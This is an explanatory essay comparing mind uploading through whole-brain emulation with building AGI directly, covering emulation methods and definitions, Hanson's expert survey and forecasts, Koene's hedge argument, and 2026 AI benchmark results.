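# Mind uploading as a route to general intelligence, compared with building AGI directly

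## What mind uploading is and how it would produce general intelligence

Mind uploading is the hypothetical copying of a person's mind, including their memories and character, from the brain to a computer. The usual proposal is whole-brain emulation, which would involve measuring a brain in fine detail, building a computer model that reproduces how its parts work, and running the model with a virtual or robot body. Nobody has yet faithfully emulated any animal, not even a millimetre-long worm. Mind uploading is still discussed as a possible route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an artificial system that matches people across nearly all cognitive work, because human brains already do that work. A good enough emulation of a human brain would do it too, without anyone having to design the intelligence themselves.

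The parts to copy are mostly neurons, cells that take in signals, combine them and pass the result on. A synapse is a junction where one neuron acts on another. A spike is the short electrical pulse that a typical neuron fires when its inputs push it over a threshold. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the neuron counts for the animals most relevant here. The last column is calculated by division.

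| Animal | Neurons | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | – |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | about 470 |
| Mouse | 63–70 million | 450–500 |
| Human | 86 billion | 1,200–1,400 |

Human synapses are harder to count. Estimates for the whole brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The most precise estimate, 164 trillion give or take 17%, covers only the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer.

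The roboticist Hans Moravec gave mind uploading a well-known early form in *Mind Children* (1988), where he imagined a robot surgeon replacing a patient's brain with a computer simulation, one thin layer at a time, while the patient stayed awake. In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), usually known as the roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University, treated uploading as an engineering problem. They asked what technologies it would require and how finely the brain would have to be copied. Nobody could answer the second question, so they laid out a range of levels of detail. At one level the model tracks spiking neurons; at a much finer level, as Schons recounts in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, it tracks the random movements of every molecule. Each finer level requires more measurement and more computing.

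### Why a working copy would be a general intelligence

The argument starts from human intelligence, the one kind of general intelligence that certainly exists. A person can learn a trade, follow a proof, or adapt when a plan fails, and all of this depends on physical events in the brain. If a computer could reproduce those events closely enough, it should respond as the brain would, in both familiar and new situations, and learn as the brain does. It would then meet the definition of AGI above.

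The weak point in the argument that uploading would produce general intelligence is its assumption that sufficiently powerful computers could in principle perform any cognitive task a brain can. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, starts from this assumption in its study of the brain's computing power, but some philosophers and neuroscientists reject it. The argument does not need to assume that the copy would be conscious or be the same person as the original, because AGI as defined here concerns only what a system can do.

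Engineers build large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, by training them. As Schons describes the process, a model starts with random internal numbers, called weights, and uses them to predict the next piece of a text. An algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and the cycle repeats across an enormous quantity of writing. As with emulation, nobody designs the resulting abilities by hand. But training searches for whatever weights give the right outputs, whereas an emulator would take its settings, as far as possible, from measurements of a brain.

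People building an upload would still need to know how each type of neuron responds to its inputs and how synapses change with use. They would not need a theory of how billions of these parts produce reasoning or language, just as someone can photocopy a page in a language they cannot read if the copier is sharp enough.

In the companion essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons compares language models with aeroplanes, which fly using jet engines and metal frames instead of a bird's muscles and feathers. The comparison fairly describes the difference in method. It also shows why emulation is only one possible route, because aeroplanes still fly, and an AGI with nothing brain-like inside it would still be an AGI.

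### Emulation and simulation

The case for copying a brain depends on distinguishing simulation from emulation, though people often use the words interchangeably. Zanichelli and colleagues take their definitions from the 2008 roadmap. A *simulation* matches a system's outputs when given the same inputs and starting conditions, but doesn't necessarily reproduce their internal causes. An *emulation* matches the outputs by implementing the same internal causes, at a chosen level of detail.

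A language model trained on someone's diary, for example, learns the statistical patterns of the text and can produce new entries in the writer's style, with the writer's opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely invent something plausible. A true emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory from the traces that hold it, or report that there is none. The diary contains far less information than one would need to determine the state of the brain that wrote it, and many different brains could have written the same pages.

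This is a convincing point about copying a person, but it is less relevant to general intelligence. Zanichelli and colleagues add that the diary model would probably fail in novel situations. That is reasonable for a model trained on one diary, but a model trained on the writing of millions of people has far more to generalise from. A simulation could be very capable even if it were a very poor copy of any particular person.

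Whether a model emulates or simulates a brain depends on the chosen level of detail. For example, a model could reproduce every connection in a brain but treat each neuron as a point neuron, a unit with no spatial shape that sums its inputs and fires at a threshold. This model emulates the network, because the spikes travel along the real routes. But it only simulates each cell, because the equation for the neuron gives roughly the right spikes without the channels and molecules that produce them. Whether that is good enough depends on whether anything important happens below the chosen level. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) counts ion concentrations, chemical tags on proteins and the density of receptors as parts of the brain's state. It also defines an emulation as a "mechanistic simulation", so the vocabulary is far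 from settled. Carboncopies, the foundation where Linssen and Koene both work, holds that the purpose of an emulation determines the resolution it needs.

To stop the term from stretching to cover any large neural model, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web edition of the report, set out criteria for a "minimal brain emulation". The model must

- cover approximately all the brain's neurons;
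- follow an accurate connectome, that is, a map of which neurons connect to which, synapse by synapse;
- represent the diversity of cell types;
- use at least point neurons;
- run at the timescale of neuronal spiking.

A model can have as many neurons as a human brain without meeting the criteria on this list. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons, about the number in a human brain, but it fails the second criterion. Schons notes that they extrapolated its wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which was far too coarse to show individual cells. The first criterion is open to dispute because the two editions define a "whole brain" differently. The web edition requires 95% of neurons across 95% of the volume, while the other edition requires 90% of neurons. A well-known fruit-fly model, also from 2024, includes about 127,400 of the fly's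 roughly 140,000 neurons, or 91%, so it falls short only under the web edition.

A model that meets the minimum criteria is only a candidate emulation, and researchers must still compare its predictions with a real brain to see whether it is accurate. The five criteria do not include learning. Schons uses a stricter working definition, "biologically faithful" emulation, which adds the growth and pruning of connections, neurons modelled in several compartments, non-neuronal cells, interacting systems of chemical signals, and a virtual body. The learning requirement matters most for AGI. A model with frozen synapses might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong written with the help of an AI model. It could not form new memories, and so could hardly learn a job, which means that a minimal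 emulation of a human brain would fall short of general intelligence.

### From a living brain to a running model

**Recording.** The work begins with living brains, because dead tissue has no activity to measure. Neuroscientists either insert electrodes, which record individual spikes from hundreds to a few thousand cells, or give neurons a fluorescent protein that glows with activity and film them through a microscope. With optogenetics, a method that makes chosen neurons sensitive to light, they can also switch cells on or off and watch how the rest of the network responds. This reveals causal links, whereas passive recording shows only correlations. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the recordings help researchers set the model's parameters and later check the model.

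These methods are invasive but don't destroy the brain, and they reach only a very small part of a human brain. The optical techniques are not currently viable in people. Surgeons have placed high-density probes in patients during operations and recorded around 100 neurons at a time, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. Knowledge of how human neurons behave would therefore have to come largely from other animals and from slices of living tissue that surgeons removed for medical reasons.

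**Preserving and scanning.** This step destroys the brain. After death, technicians fix the tissue chemically to hold its structure, remove the brain and cut it into sections, often only tens of nanometres thick. Electron microscopes then image each section. An alternative is expansion microscopy, in which preserved tissue swells in a gel until ordinary light microscopes can resolve the synapses. It also keeps molecular labels that electron microscopy mostly misses.

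The LessWrong post argues that even a future scanner probably could not spare the original brain. Distinguishing synapses requires a resolution of about 15 nanometres. Functional MRI reaches about 100 micrometres, which is more than 6,000 times too coarse, and two-photon microscopy reaches about one micrometre but images only a millimetre deep. These figures are rough, but the gap is so wide that better ones would hardly change the conclusion. If scanning destroys the brain, any recordings of the individual must be made beforehand, and a team that later discovers it failed to capture some crucial molecule cannot go back for it.

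**Tracing the wiring.** The remaining work needs only the images. Software aligns them into a three-dimensional volume, traces the outline of each neuron from section to section, and marks the synapses. It makes mistakes, such as splitting one neuron into two or merging two into one. People have to find and correct these, and this proofreading is slow and expensive. The resulting map of neurons and synapses is called the connectome.

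A connectome maps a brain's wiring but leaves out most of the values needed to simulate it. Each model neuron is an equation with adjustable parameters, such as how fast the cell recovers after a spike or how strongly a given synapse acts on it. According to Schons, even a single digital neuron with a few synapses has at least hundreds of these parameters. Where recordings of neural activity exist, researchers adjust the parameters until the model neurons behave like the real ones, but nearly all of a human brain will lack such recordings. Researchers therefore plan to study small animals in which they can measure both wiring and activity, learn how a cell's structure and molecules predict its behaviour, and apply the same rules to the human connectome. Nobody has yet shown that this works at scale, and Carboncopies regards turning connectomes into working models as the primary challenge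 today.

**Running the model.** The computer calculates each neuron's state over a tiny interval, passes the effect of any spikes to the neurons downstream, and repeats this for the next interval. When researchers activated the simulated taste neurons that respond to sugar in the fruit-fly model, activity spread through the connectome to a motor neuron that extends the proboscis, the fly's feeding organ. Simulating the human brain's 86 billion neurons in real time would take an enormous computer.

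**Connecting a body.** The model needs signals that represent light, sound, touch and probably hormones, in a form its sensory neurons can receive. Other software has to translate the activity of its motor neurons into movement or speech. Each movement changes what the senses pick up next, so running the brain and body together may reveal errors that a short test of one circuit would miss. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore treat the body as part of the test, because if the emulation behaves differently from the original, something in the earlier steps was missing or wrong.

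### A generic brain or a particular person

Everything described so far could produce either an upload or a generic emulation. An upload has to preserve one person's memories, habits and temperament. A generic emulation is a working model of a human-type brain, built from many people's data, that doesn't represent any particular person. AGI requires only a generic emulation, because general intelligence does not depend on whose memories a brain holds. People who have forgotten their childhoods can still reason, talk and learn. An emulation with muddled memories and a temperament that none of its donors would recognise would fail as an upload, but it could still have general intelligence.

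Pooling also makes the data easier to collect, since recordings, molecular measurements and wiring don't all have to come from one brain. The first connectome, a worm's, was published in 1986 and pooled data from three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and an adult male. It was useful because worms are wired very similarly, though some synapses differ even between genetically identical individuals.

Human wiring is a harder case. According to the LessWrong post, most of the differences between people are in the wiring, and a vast amount of it presumably comes from a lifetime of experience. If so, one cannot simply average connectomes, since there is no reason to expect that blending the synapses of a Finnish speaker and a Korean speaker would produce a brain that speaks either language. A generic emulation would more plausibly combine shared rules, such as how each type of cell responds, with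 the wiring of a single donor, which would make it close to an inaccurate upload of that donor. The other possibility is to build an immature brain and raise it. That would avoid copying anybody's memories, but it would depend entirely on getting right the update rules by which neurons and synapses change with activity.

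## The case that copying a brain is the surer route

People who favour emulation as a route to AGI tend to concede that it would be slow and expensive. What they claim for it is certainty. Someone building AGI directly might be one good idea away from success, or fifty, and has no way of telling which. Someone copying a brain at least knows that the original works. As numbered premises, their argument is:

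1. Human brains have general intelligence, so general intelligence is physically possible.
2. A copy made at a low enough level will work as the original does, even if its makers do not understand how thought arises.
3. The remaining work is to scan a brain, trace its wiring and build a large enough computer, and engineers can measure their progress on all of it.
4. Direct AGI may still need new ideas, and nobody knows how many.

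Emulation could be the surer route without being the faster one. Building AGI directly may require many new ideas, but it may also require none, in which case it would arrive while researchers were still imaging brain tissue. The premises support only the narrower conclusion that if direct research stalls, emulation should eventually succeed with enough money and time.

### Copying without understanding

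The first premise is hard to dispute, but it supports both approaches. If a brain made of cells can be generally intelligent, perhaps a quite different machine can be too. Emulation also has a working example to copy, including any important features that nobody has thought to look for.

It is more doubtful that anyone can copy those features without understanding them. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, relies on this idea in *The Age of Em* (2016), where he assumes that companies can make brain emulations, or "ems", cheaply and works out what sort of economy would follow. When the science journalist John Horgan asked him for a sound-bite version in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson used the programmer's word "port", which means to get a program running on a different kind of machine. One way to do this is to write software that imitates the old machine, so that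 the program runs as before and nobody has to read it. Hanson accepts that this approach has limits. In his book, brains "remain poorly understood" even after ems arrive, so people can copy ems and change their speed but can make only a limited set of tweaks to how they think.

Copying a brain still requires a theory of how its cells work, though not a theory of thought. Hanson, explaining *The Age of Em*, lists good models of every kind of brain cell as a requirement, along with powerful computers and fine-grained scans.

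How much theory brain emulation requires depends on how much a scan can capture. If instruments could read every relevant value off every synapse, researchers could copy a brain without understanding it, much as someone can photocopy a page in an unknown language. But they will have to infer most of the values using rules, without understanding the brain well enough to catch the wrong ones. If a finished emulation fell into something like a seizure, its builders could compare its activity with recordings from real brains, but without knowing what the circuits do, they would struggle to tell whether the cause was a faulty rule for synapse strength or a molecule that nobody had measured.

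Learning makes emulating a brain harder. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that getting the rules by which a brain learns right almost certainly requires understanding the molecular machinery behind them, because curves fitted to laboratory stimulation may not hold for natural brain activity. An AGI has to learn, so the builders can't leave those rules out.

Proponents reasonably reply that a theory of cells is much smaller than a theory of thought, and that researchers can test it on one cell, or one small animal, at a time. The LessWrong post is sceptical of emulation overall, but it grants that the equations for how a neuron responds over milliseconds are backed by decades of experiments. It also treats working out the rules as closer to a task the field does once than one it repeats for each brain, since most differences between people lie in their wiring.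 Brains also tolerate a good deal of damage, and patients who lose large amounts of tissue can still think and speak.

The point about damage is the weakest of these. A mistaken rule would do something closer to making every synapse slightly wrong in the same direction than to removing one region. Drugs such as benzodiazepines, which act on one kind of receptor throughout the brain, can impair memory formation while leaving the wiring intact. The rest of the reply holds up, but it supports a more modest premise. The builders of an emulation don't need to explain reasoning or language, but they do need a predictive theory of brain cells, and that theory is unfinished.

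### Known engineering and unknown ideas

The third and fourth premises belong together. Connectomics teams, who map the wiring of brains, can count the cubic millimetres they image in a day and the hours they spend proofreading each neuron, and chip designers can count FLOP/s per dollar. Nobody can measure the ideas that AI researchers still need in this way, and researchers can't budget for having a crucial insight next year.

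The startup Eon Systems wants to copy real brains neuron by neuron rather than build AI, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. It has connected a model of more than 125,000 fly neurons to a virtual body, and it plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years and eventually a human brain. In effect, the company treats emulation as an engineering project it can schedule. Going from fly to mouse would multiply the number of neurons by about 560, and going from mouse to human would multiply it by roughly another 1,200.

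However, a bigger version of the same model would not be enough. Eon's published brain code is based on the academic fly model from 2024, and when The Decoder reported on the company, Eon had not released the new part, which links the brain to the body. The next step requires a mouse connectome, which nobody has. Eon wants to run emulation as an engineering programme, but it is still some way from showing that emulation is ready to be run that way.

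The roundworm is a more serious problem for the third premise. Biologists have had its connectome for about forty years, and simulating 300 simple neurons takes little computing by modern standards. If scanning, tracing and computing were all that remained, somebody should have emulated the worm long ago. Researchers still lack mostly the cell models, and there is no obvious way to measure progress on them. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of discussion notes on Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, relays his point that the order in which scanning, hardware and modelling mature affects how much warning people will get. If modelling comes last, scanning speed and chip prices could appear sufficient for years before anyone produces an emulation.

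Schons's own forecast, quoted in the LessWrong post, shows how much is unknown. Even if a small brain is successfully emulated first, he says, a human emulation could easily cost ten times his estimate, and his date could be off by 20 to 50 years. He adds that scientists might discover tomorrow that modelling a neuron accurately takes hundreds of molecular labels rather than a few.

Proponents could answer that missing facts are still easier to deal with than missing ideas. A laboratory can list the molecules it needs to test and work through them, however many there are, but nobody can list the ideas they haven't had. Proponents could add that emulation research is small and poorly funded, so its slow progress is weak evidence of how hard the problem is. Both points seem fair, but they defend emulation as a search requiring an unknown amount of work. Under the third premise, it was supposed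 to be closer to a construction project, where the work can be planned in advance.

### Hanson's survey

Hanson sought evidence that many of the ideas needed to build AGI directly are still missing. Starting in 2012, he asked AI researchers he met, all with at least 20 years in their subfield, how much of the distance to human-level ability it had covered in the past 20 years. His own guess for the area he knew best was 5–10%, with no noticeable acceleration.

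The forecasting research group AI Impacts lists the answers by name in its *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014, since updated). Melanie Mitchell gave 5% for analogical reasoning, Murray Shanahan 10% for knowledge representation, and Claire Cardie 20% for natural language processing. Aaron Dollar put robotic grasping at less than 1%. Boi Faltings, by contrast, thought constraint satisfaction, a kind of puzzle-solving under fixed rules, had passed human level 20 years earlier.

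Hanson then assumed that progress would continue at the same rate, so a subfield that covered 5% of the distance to human level in 20 years would need 400 years to cover all of it, and one that covered 10% would need 200. He therefore wrote in the essay *Researcher returns diminish* that a typical subfield should take two to four centuries to reach human level. He expected broad AI to take longer still, because it would need most subfields to get there. He thought ems would probably arrive within about a century, though he wrote that whether ems or AI came first mattered more to his argument than the date.

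His arithmetic holds up. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) runs the same extrapolation from 2020 and gets a median of 372 years. An answer of 5% progress in the 20 years to 2012 implies 400 years in total, of which 28 had passed by 2020. The sample is much less reliable, since it consists of about 15 answers that Hanson collected in various social settings. The summary on the 2014 page mentions only one researcher who saw progress speeding up, but the table beneath it records four, along with three who saw no change and two who saw it slowing.

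AI Impacts also put a similar question to machine-learning researchers in 2016, and got very different results.

| Who answered | Answers | Median years from 2020 to human level |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's sample, 2012–2017 | about 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in subfield | 69 | 24 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years | 8 | 142 |

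When AI Impacts asked Hanson about the gap, he pointed out that he had questioned only veterans. Restricting the 2016 survey to veterans closes part of the gap, though it leaves just eight people. Veterans may be better judges, or their long careers may include slow decades that are a poor guide to the current pace. In 2016, 67% of all respondents thought progress was accelerating. Grace (2015) had already noted, in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, that surveys asking directly for a date put human-level AI 30 or 40 years away, while the progress estimates implied a far longer wait. One explanation she offered was that the sample, being so small, happened to draw on slow subfields or on researchers who are hard to impress.

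Assuming linear progress is a bigger weakness than the sample. If the computing available to AI researchers had grown a thousandfold over the 20 years they were judging, continuing "at the same rate" for 372 years would mean 18.6 more thousandfold increases, or a factor of about 10^56. Hardly anyone believes AGI needs that much more computing. More plausibly, apparent progress speeds up as the inputs increase, so the first 5% can take far longer than the last.

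Some readers accepted that ems would come first but thought ordinary AI would follow within hours, because ems could do the research. As Hanson states their case, a million top researchers, each 100 times as good as the average and running at a million times human speed, would do 100 billion times the work of today's thousand or so and finish three centuries of progress in a tenth of a second. He answers that each of these fast ems would cost at least a million times as much as one at human speed, so the economy would have to grow enormously first. He also notes that research progress, where economists have measured it, seems to rise with something like the square root of the number of researchers. Even then, three centuries of progress would take only a little over eight hours, since the square root of 100 billion is about 316,000. His answer therefore depends on the cost and on his claim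 that most useful innovation happens outside formal research.

### How far Hanson has changed his mind

In a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson still thought human-level AI was at least a century away. He had seen excitement over impressive demonstrations before, and thought that intelligence consists of many tools, none fully general, which people would have to build piece by piece. He said he would be interested in examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, since these could change his view.

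In another essay, *Why age of em will happen*, Hanson reports becoming much more confident. The book had said that its analysis would usefully inform at least 5% of future situations, without assuming that its premises were true. He now gave an 80% chance that it would be a useful guide, though the two figures measure slightly different things and the claim itself had changed. The period he offers to bet on begins once ems are as cheap as a median human worker, and the book would count as relevant even if ems earned only 10% of world income. Other software could be doing most of the world's mental work by then, so his greater confidence that ems would find jobs doesn't support the case that they come first.

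Hanson commits himself even less in a later essay, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes. There he expects AI to dominate the next economy, perhaps as brain emulations but perhaps in "more alien forms". He still expects ems to come before AGI built from scratch, though, and made a bet with the researcher Matthew Barnett that they will. In *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, Barnett asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus about the outcome. The combined forecast of the 71 people who answered was a 3% chance that Hanson would win.

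### Missing ideas after 2022

Language models allow a fairly direct check on Hanson's method, and language was one of the faster subfields in the survey. Cardie's 2013 estimate of 20% works out at one percentage point a year. At that rate, language ability in 2026 would be about 33% of the way to human level. Henry Kautz's 2016 estimate of 10% would put it at 15%. Both figures are very hard to reconcile with programs that hold long conversations, translate and write working software.

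These programs are also evidence against the idea of many separate tools. The survey treated language, reasoning and knowledge representation as different fields, each with its own remaining work. A single training method has since advanced all three at once, which looks a lot like the kind of innovation Hanson said could change his view.

The second premise is weaker too. When Hanson compared ems with the alternative, he had in mind "hand-coded algorithms including statistics", and on that assumption copying a brain was the only way to get intelligence without first understanding it. Training is now another way, since engineers can build a language model without being able to explain most of what it has learned. Emulation still has the advantage of copying something already known to work.

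The number of missing ideas is still unknown, and none of this proves that it is zero. The survey's lowest scores included robotic grasping, and success with text is weak evidence about physical manipulation. Proponents of emulation can also say, as Hanson did in 2019, that each wave of AI has impressed people and then run into tasks they hadn't thought about. But before 2022 it was reasonable to assume that many ideas were missing, and an advocate of emulation now has to argue that they are.

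### Koene's hedge

Randal Koene of Carboncopies argues for emulation in *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (2024). He starts from an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expects direct AGI soon. Aschenbrenner measures progress in effective compute, which combines spending, better chips and better algorithms. He estimated that it would grow about 100,000-fold in four years and more than ten-billion-fold over the decade. By comparison, Moore's law in its best days gave a factor of between 10 and about 30 per decade.

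Aschenbrenner also argued that this growth cannot last. Companies can go from million-dollar models to computing clusters costing $100 billion or $1 trillion, but after that their spending is limited by the size of the economy, which grows at about 2% a year. Chipmakers can design chips specially for AI and cut the precision of their arithmetic, but they can make those gains only once. Algorithmic progress should also slow once most of the talented people who might work on AI already do. He expects "a long, slow slog" if the scale-up has not produced AGI by the early 2030s.

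Koene argues that if $1 trillion computing clusters don't produce AGI, larger ones would probably cost more than hiring human researchers to do the same work. Progress would then depend on new insights, which "may very well have to come from the human brain". Emulation research takes years to build up, so anyone who wants the option in the 2030s should start now. Emulation can be worth pursuing as a hedge even if AGI is more likely to be built directly, but only if several other assumptions hold.

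The hedge matters only if the scale-up ends before AGI arrives. Aschenbrenner thought AGI was most likely to come late in this decade, so on his view the hedge covers the less likely outcome. He also called algorithmic progress the hardest part to predict, and a few good discoveries could keep growth going after the money runs short. Koene expected the answer to be clear within a few years of 2024, but on Aschenbrenner's timeline it won't be clear until the early 2030s.

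The missing insights must also be ones the brain can supply and researchers would struggle to find elsewhere. Koene suggests this is possible but does not argue for it at length. Recent progress in language models gives some reason for doubt, because it has come largely from more computing, more data and better training, with little help from new discoveries about the brain.

The argument also requires emulation to be a better source of insight than ordinary neuroscience, which is cheaper. Koene gives two reasons. Neuroscientists tend to study one region at a time, such as the visual cortex or the memory circuits around the hippocampus, but he suspects that general intelligence depends on several different algorithms working together. He also wants models that follow the actual circuits in a scanned piece of tissue, so that researchers could trace a single thought from beginning to end and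 check each cause along the way, rather than rely on correlations as much of the field does. This is a good argument for ambitious circuit mapping, but it is less clear that researchers must map a whole human brain before they learn anything useful.

Finally, the case holds only if whatever stalls direct AGI doesn't stall emulation too. A human emulation would need an enormous computer, so a slowdown in chip improvement would hold back both routes. Koene's own cost test could also count against emulation. The LessWrong post estimates that emulations would cost tens to hundreds of times as much as people for the same amount of thinking, so a company that gave up on a trillion-dollar cluster because human researchers were cheaper would have the same reason to turn down an emulated researcher. Koene could reply that he wants emulation for what it would teach, and that a single expensive copy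 might teach a great deal.

With that reply, though, he would give up the idea of copying without understanding. Hanson's ems are useful even if nobody ever works out how they think, but Koene wants researchers to work out how the brain thinks and use its methods. The resulting AGI could well be brain-like AI rather than a copy of a brain.

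## The case that AGI will be built without copying a brain

People who expect direct AGI to come first doubt that the research will stall, which is the risk Koene wants to insure against. They argue that engineers can ignore how the brain works as long as they reproduce what it does. Engineers can also test each step cheaply and sell the result, whereas an emulation is worth little until it is nearly finished. If AI companies did get stuck, emulation research would probably reveal how brains learn before anyone could copy a whole one, so somebody would build brain-like AI first.

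### Aircraft and birds

The usual comparison is with flight. Many early experimenters built flapping wings. Around 1800 the English engineer George Cayley realised that a machine could get its lift from fixed wings and its thrust from something else. In 1903 the Wright brothers flew an aeroplane that worked this way, without needing to know how a bird grows feathers.

On this view, the brain is only one way to produce intelligence, and probably a wasteful one to run on a computer. According to the LessWrong post on emulation and the AI transition, evolution worked under severe physical constraints, chemistry limits the ways a brain can learn, and much of what a brain does has nothing to do with abstract thought. A faithful emulation would have to reproduce all of this. Bostrom also thought, in *Superintelligence* (2014), that emulation is less computationally efficient than AI can be.

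Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like AGI, uses the 1972 video game *Pong* as an example. A beginner can program the game, but he says even the fastest modern computer couldn't keep up with the original if it ran the game by simulating individual transistors.

The comparison with flight has limits. Anyone can see whether a machine is flying, and engineers can measure its lift and drag, but nobody has a comparable measure of general intelligence. A team could therefore reproduce much of what brains do and still miss something. An aeroplane can carry passengers without being able to land on a branch like a bird, but an AGI has to match people at nearly all cognitive work. The Wrights also learned from birds, which they had watched twisting their wing tips to keep their balance. AI researchers have similarly borrowed from the brain, since the artificial neural network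 began as a crude model of brain cells. The history of flight is a good reason to think that a copy of the brain is unnecessary, but it doesn't show whether today's methods are enough.

### What trained systems can do in 2026

The best evidence on whether AGI will be built without copying a brain comes from tests of AI systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks. It then estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes those people if the model has a 50% chance of completing it. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) report these estimates. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into its Capabilities Index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes the index, and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) updates it.

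The third measure, ARC-AGI-3, comes from the ARC Prize Foundation. It puts a model in small game-like worlds without instructions, so the model must work out the rules and goals by experiment. People can solve all of these worlds. The foundation reported the first results in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026, revised in April) and the latest in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

| Measure | Earlier result | Recent result |
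|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4, released March 2023) | at least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, early version, 2026) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 125.8 (GPT-4) | 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6, best score at release) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

METR's time horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time, a failure rate few employers would accept, and most of the tasks involve software. METR also considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable because its current set has too few tasks that long. Epoch AI's index is useful for comparing models with each other, but no point on the scale corresponds to human ability.

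The ARC-AGI-3 score depends heavily on the harness, the software that passes a model its observations and handles its memory. The 62.7% comes from the standard harness the foundation uses to compare companies. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

In September 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, disputed the claim that AGI had arrived, according to *AGI has arrived* in the newspaper *Expansión*. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026).

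They can point out that a person learns a job over months, while a language model's weights normally stay fixed once it goes into use, so it has to rely on notes and the text in its context window. An emulation with frozen synapses would have a similar problem. The jump from 62.7% to 99.9% suggests that better handling of memory can make up for some of this, at least in small games. It is not yet known whether it can do so over a year of work.

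But neither critic gives much support to emulation. Marcus has long wanted to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, and LeCun wants to train systems that predict how the physical world behaves. If they are right about language models, the next thing to try is another way of building AI directly. The measures show that training without copying a brain already produces abilities across a wide range of cognitive work.

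### Selling the unfinished product

AI developers can try an idea on a small model, see within days whether it helps, and only then pay for a large one. They can also sell systems that fall well short of general intelligence, such as a model that writes decent code but can't run a software company, and use the income to help fund the next model. Daniel Eth (2017) notes in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* that faster computers let researchers test algorithms more quickly, and better algorithms can in turn help engineers design faster chips.

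It is hard to see how partial progress on emulation could lead to products people would buy, as partial progress on AI has. Emulating part of a brain doesn't produce something that can do part of a person's job. An emulation that behaved like a person for a minute before becoming inaccurate would probably be about as useful as a language model, which customers can already buy. This helps explain why AI attracts hundreds of billions of dollars a year while emulation gets perhaps tens of millions.

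Schons thinks brain emulation would be useful before the work is finished. He regards emulations as a tool for discovering computational solutions that evolved in brains, so that engineers can use them elsewhere, much as chemists have found drugs by studying plants. He also suggests that researchers could run some experiments on a digital brain before trying them on a living one, which would save money in areas such as mental health. Neither use requires emulating a complete human brain. A good emulation of a mouse brain might be enough, and researchers could check it against real mice as they built it.

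These are good reasons to fund the research, but they do little to help emulation produce AGI first. Savings on laboratory experiments are unlikely to pay for imaging a human brain. The other product, knowledge of how brains compute, would be worth most to companies that already build AI. They could use it without waiting for the emulation, so success at this stage might speed up work on building AGI directly.

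One weakness of the commercial argument is that customers pay for what is useful to them, which may not be generality. Airlines have bought jets steadily since the late 1950s, but the jets still cruise at about the same speed because going faster burned too much fuel. AI companies could make a lot of money from systems that write code and answer questions while making little progress on whatever is still missing for general intelligence. Revenue keeps many people working on that problem, but they may not solve it.

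### Why brain-like AI might come before a copy

Even if direct AI stalled and governments or companies invested heavily in emulation instead, Bostrom doubted that they would get an emulation first. In *Superintelligence*, he warned that a push for emulation might produce what he called neuromorphic AI, systems that "mimic some aspects of cortical organization" without reproducing neurons accurately enough to count as a copy. According to *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (Bostrom, 2014), emulation efforts would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI. They might later produce a crude emulation with a distorted, roughly human mind, and only after that a faithful upload.

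Eth gives a more detailed reason for expecting this order, by asking what each of three routes to AGI requires.

| Route | What it produces | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| De novo AGI | Intelligence from algorithms that programmers devise | Computing hardware and AI research |
| Neuromorphic AGI | Intelligence that uses some key features of the brain | Hardware and a conceptual understanding of the brain |
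| Whole-brain emulation | A model of one particular person's brain | More hardware, detailed knowledge of the brain, and nanoscale probes |

A generic emulation would fall between the last two routes. Language models fit the first route only loosely, because they are trained rather than devised, but they are clearly closer to it than to the others.

The main difference is the probes in the last row, which would be sensors small enough to record what happens inside synapses, across large circuits, in a living brain. Eth thinks emulation is unlikely without them because so much of the brain's processing goes on inside cells. Dendrites and axons do some computing, around 200 less common signalling chemicals modify what neurons do, and some signals spread through the surrounding fluid without crossing a synapse. No existing scanner can follow all this in a living brain. Somebody building brain-like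 AI can skip most of it, because if they don't know how the brain performs some step, they can write a different algorithm that does the same job.

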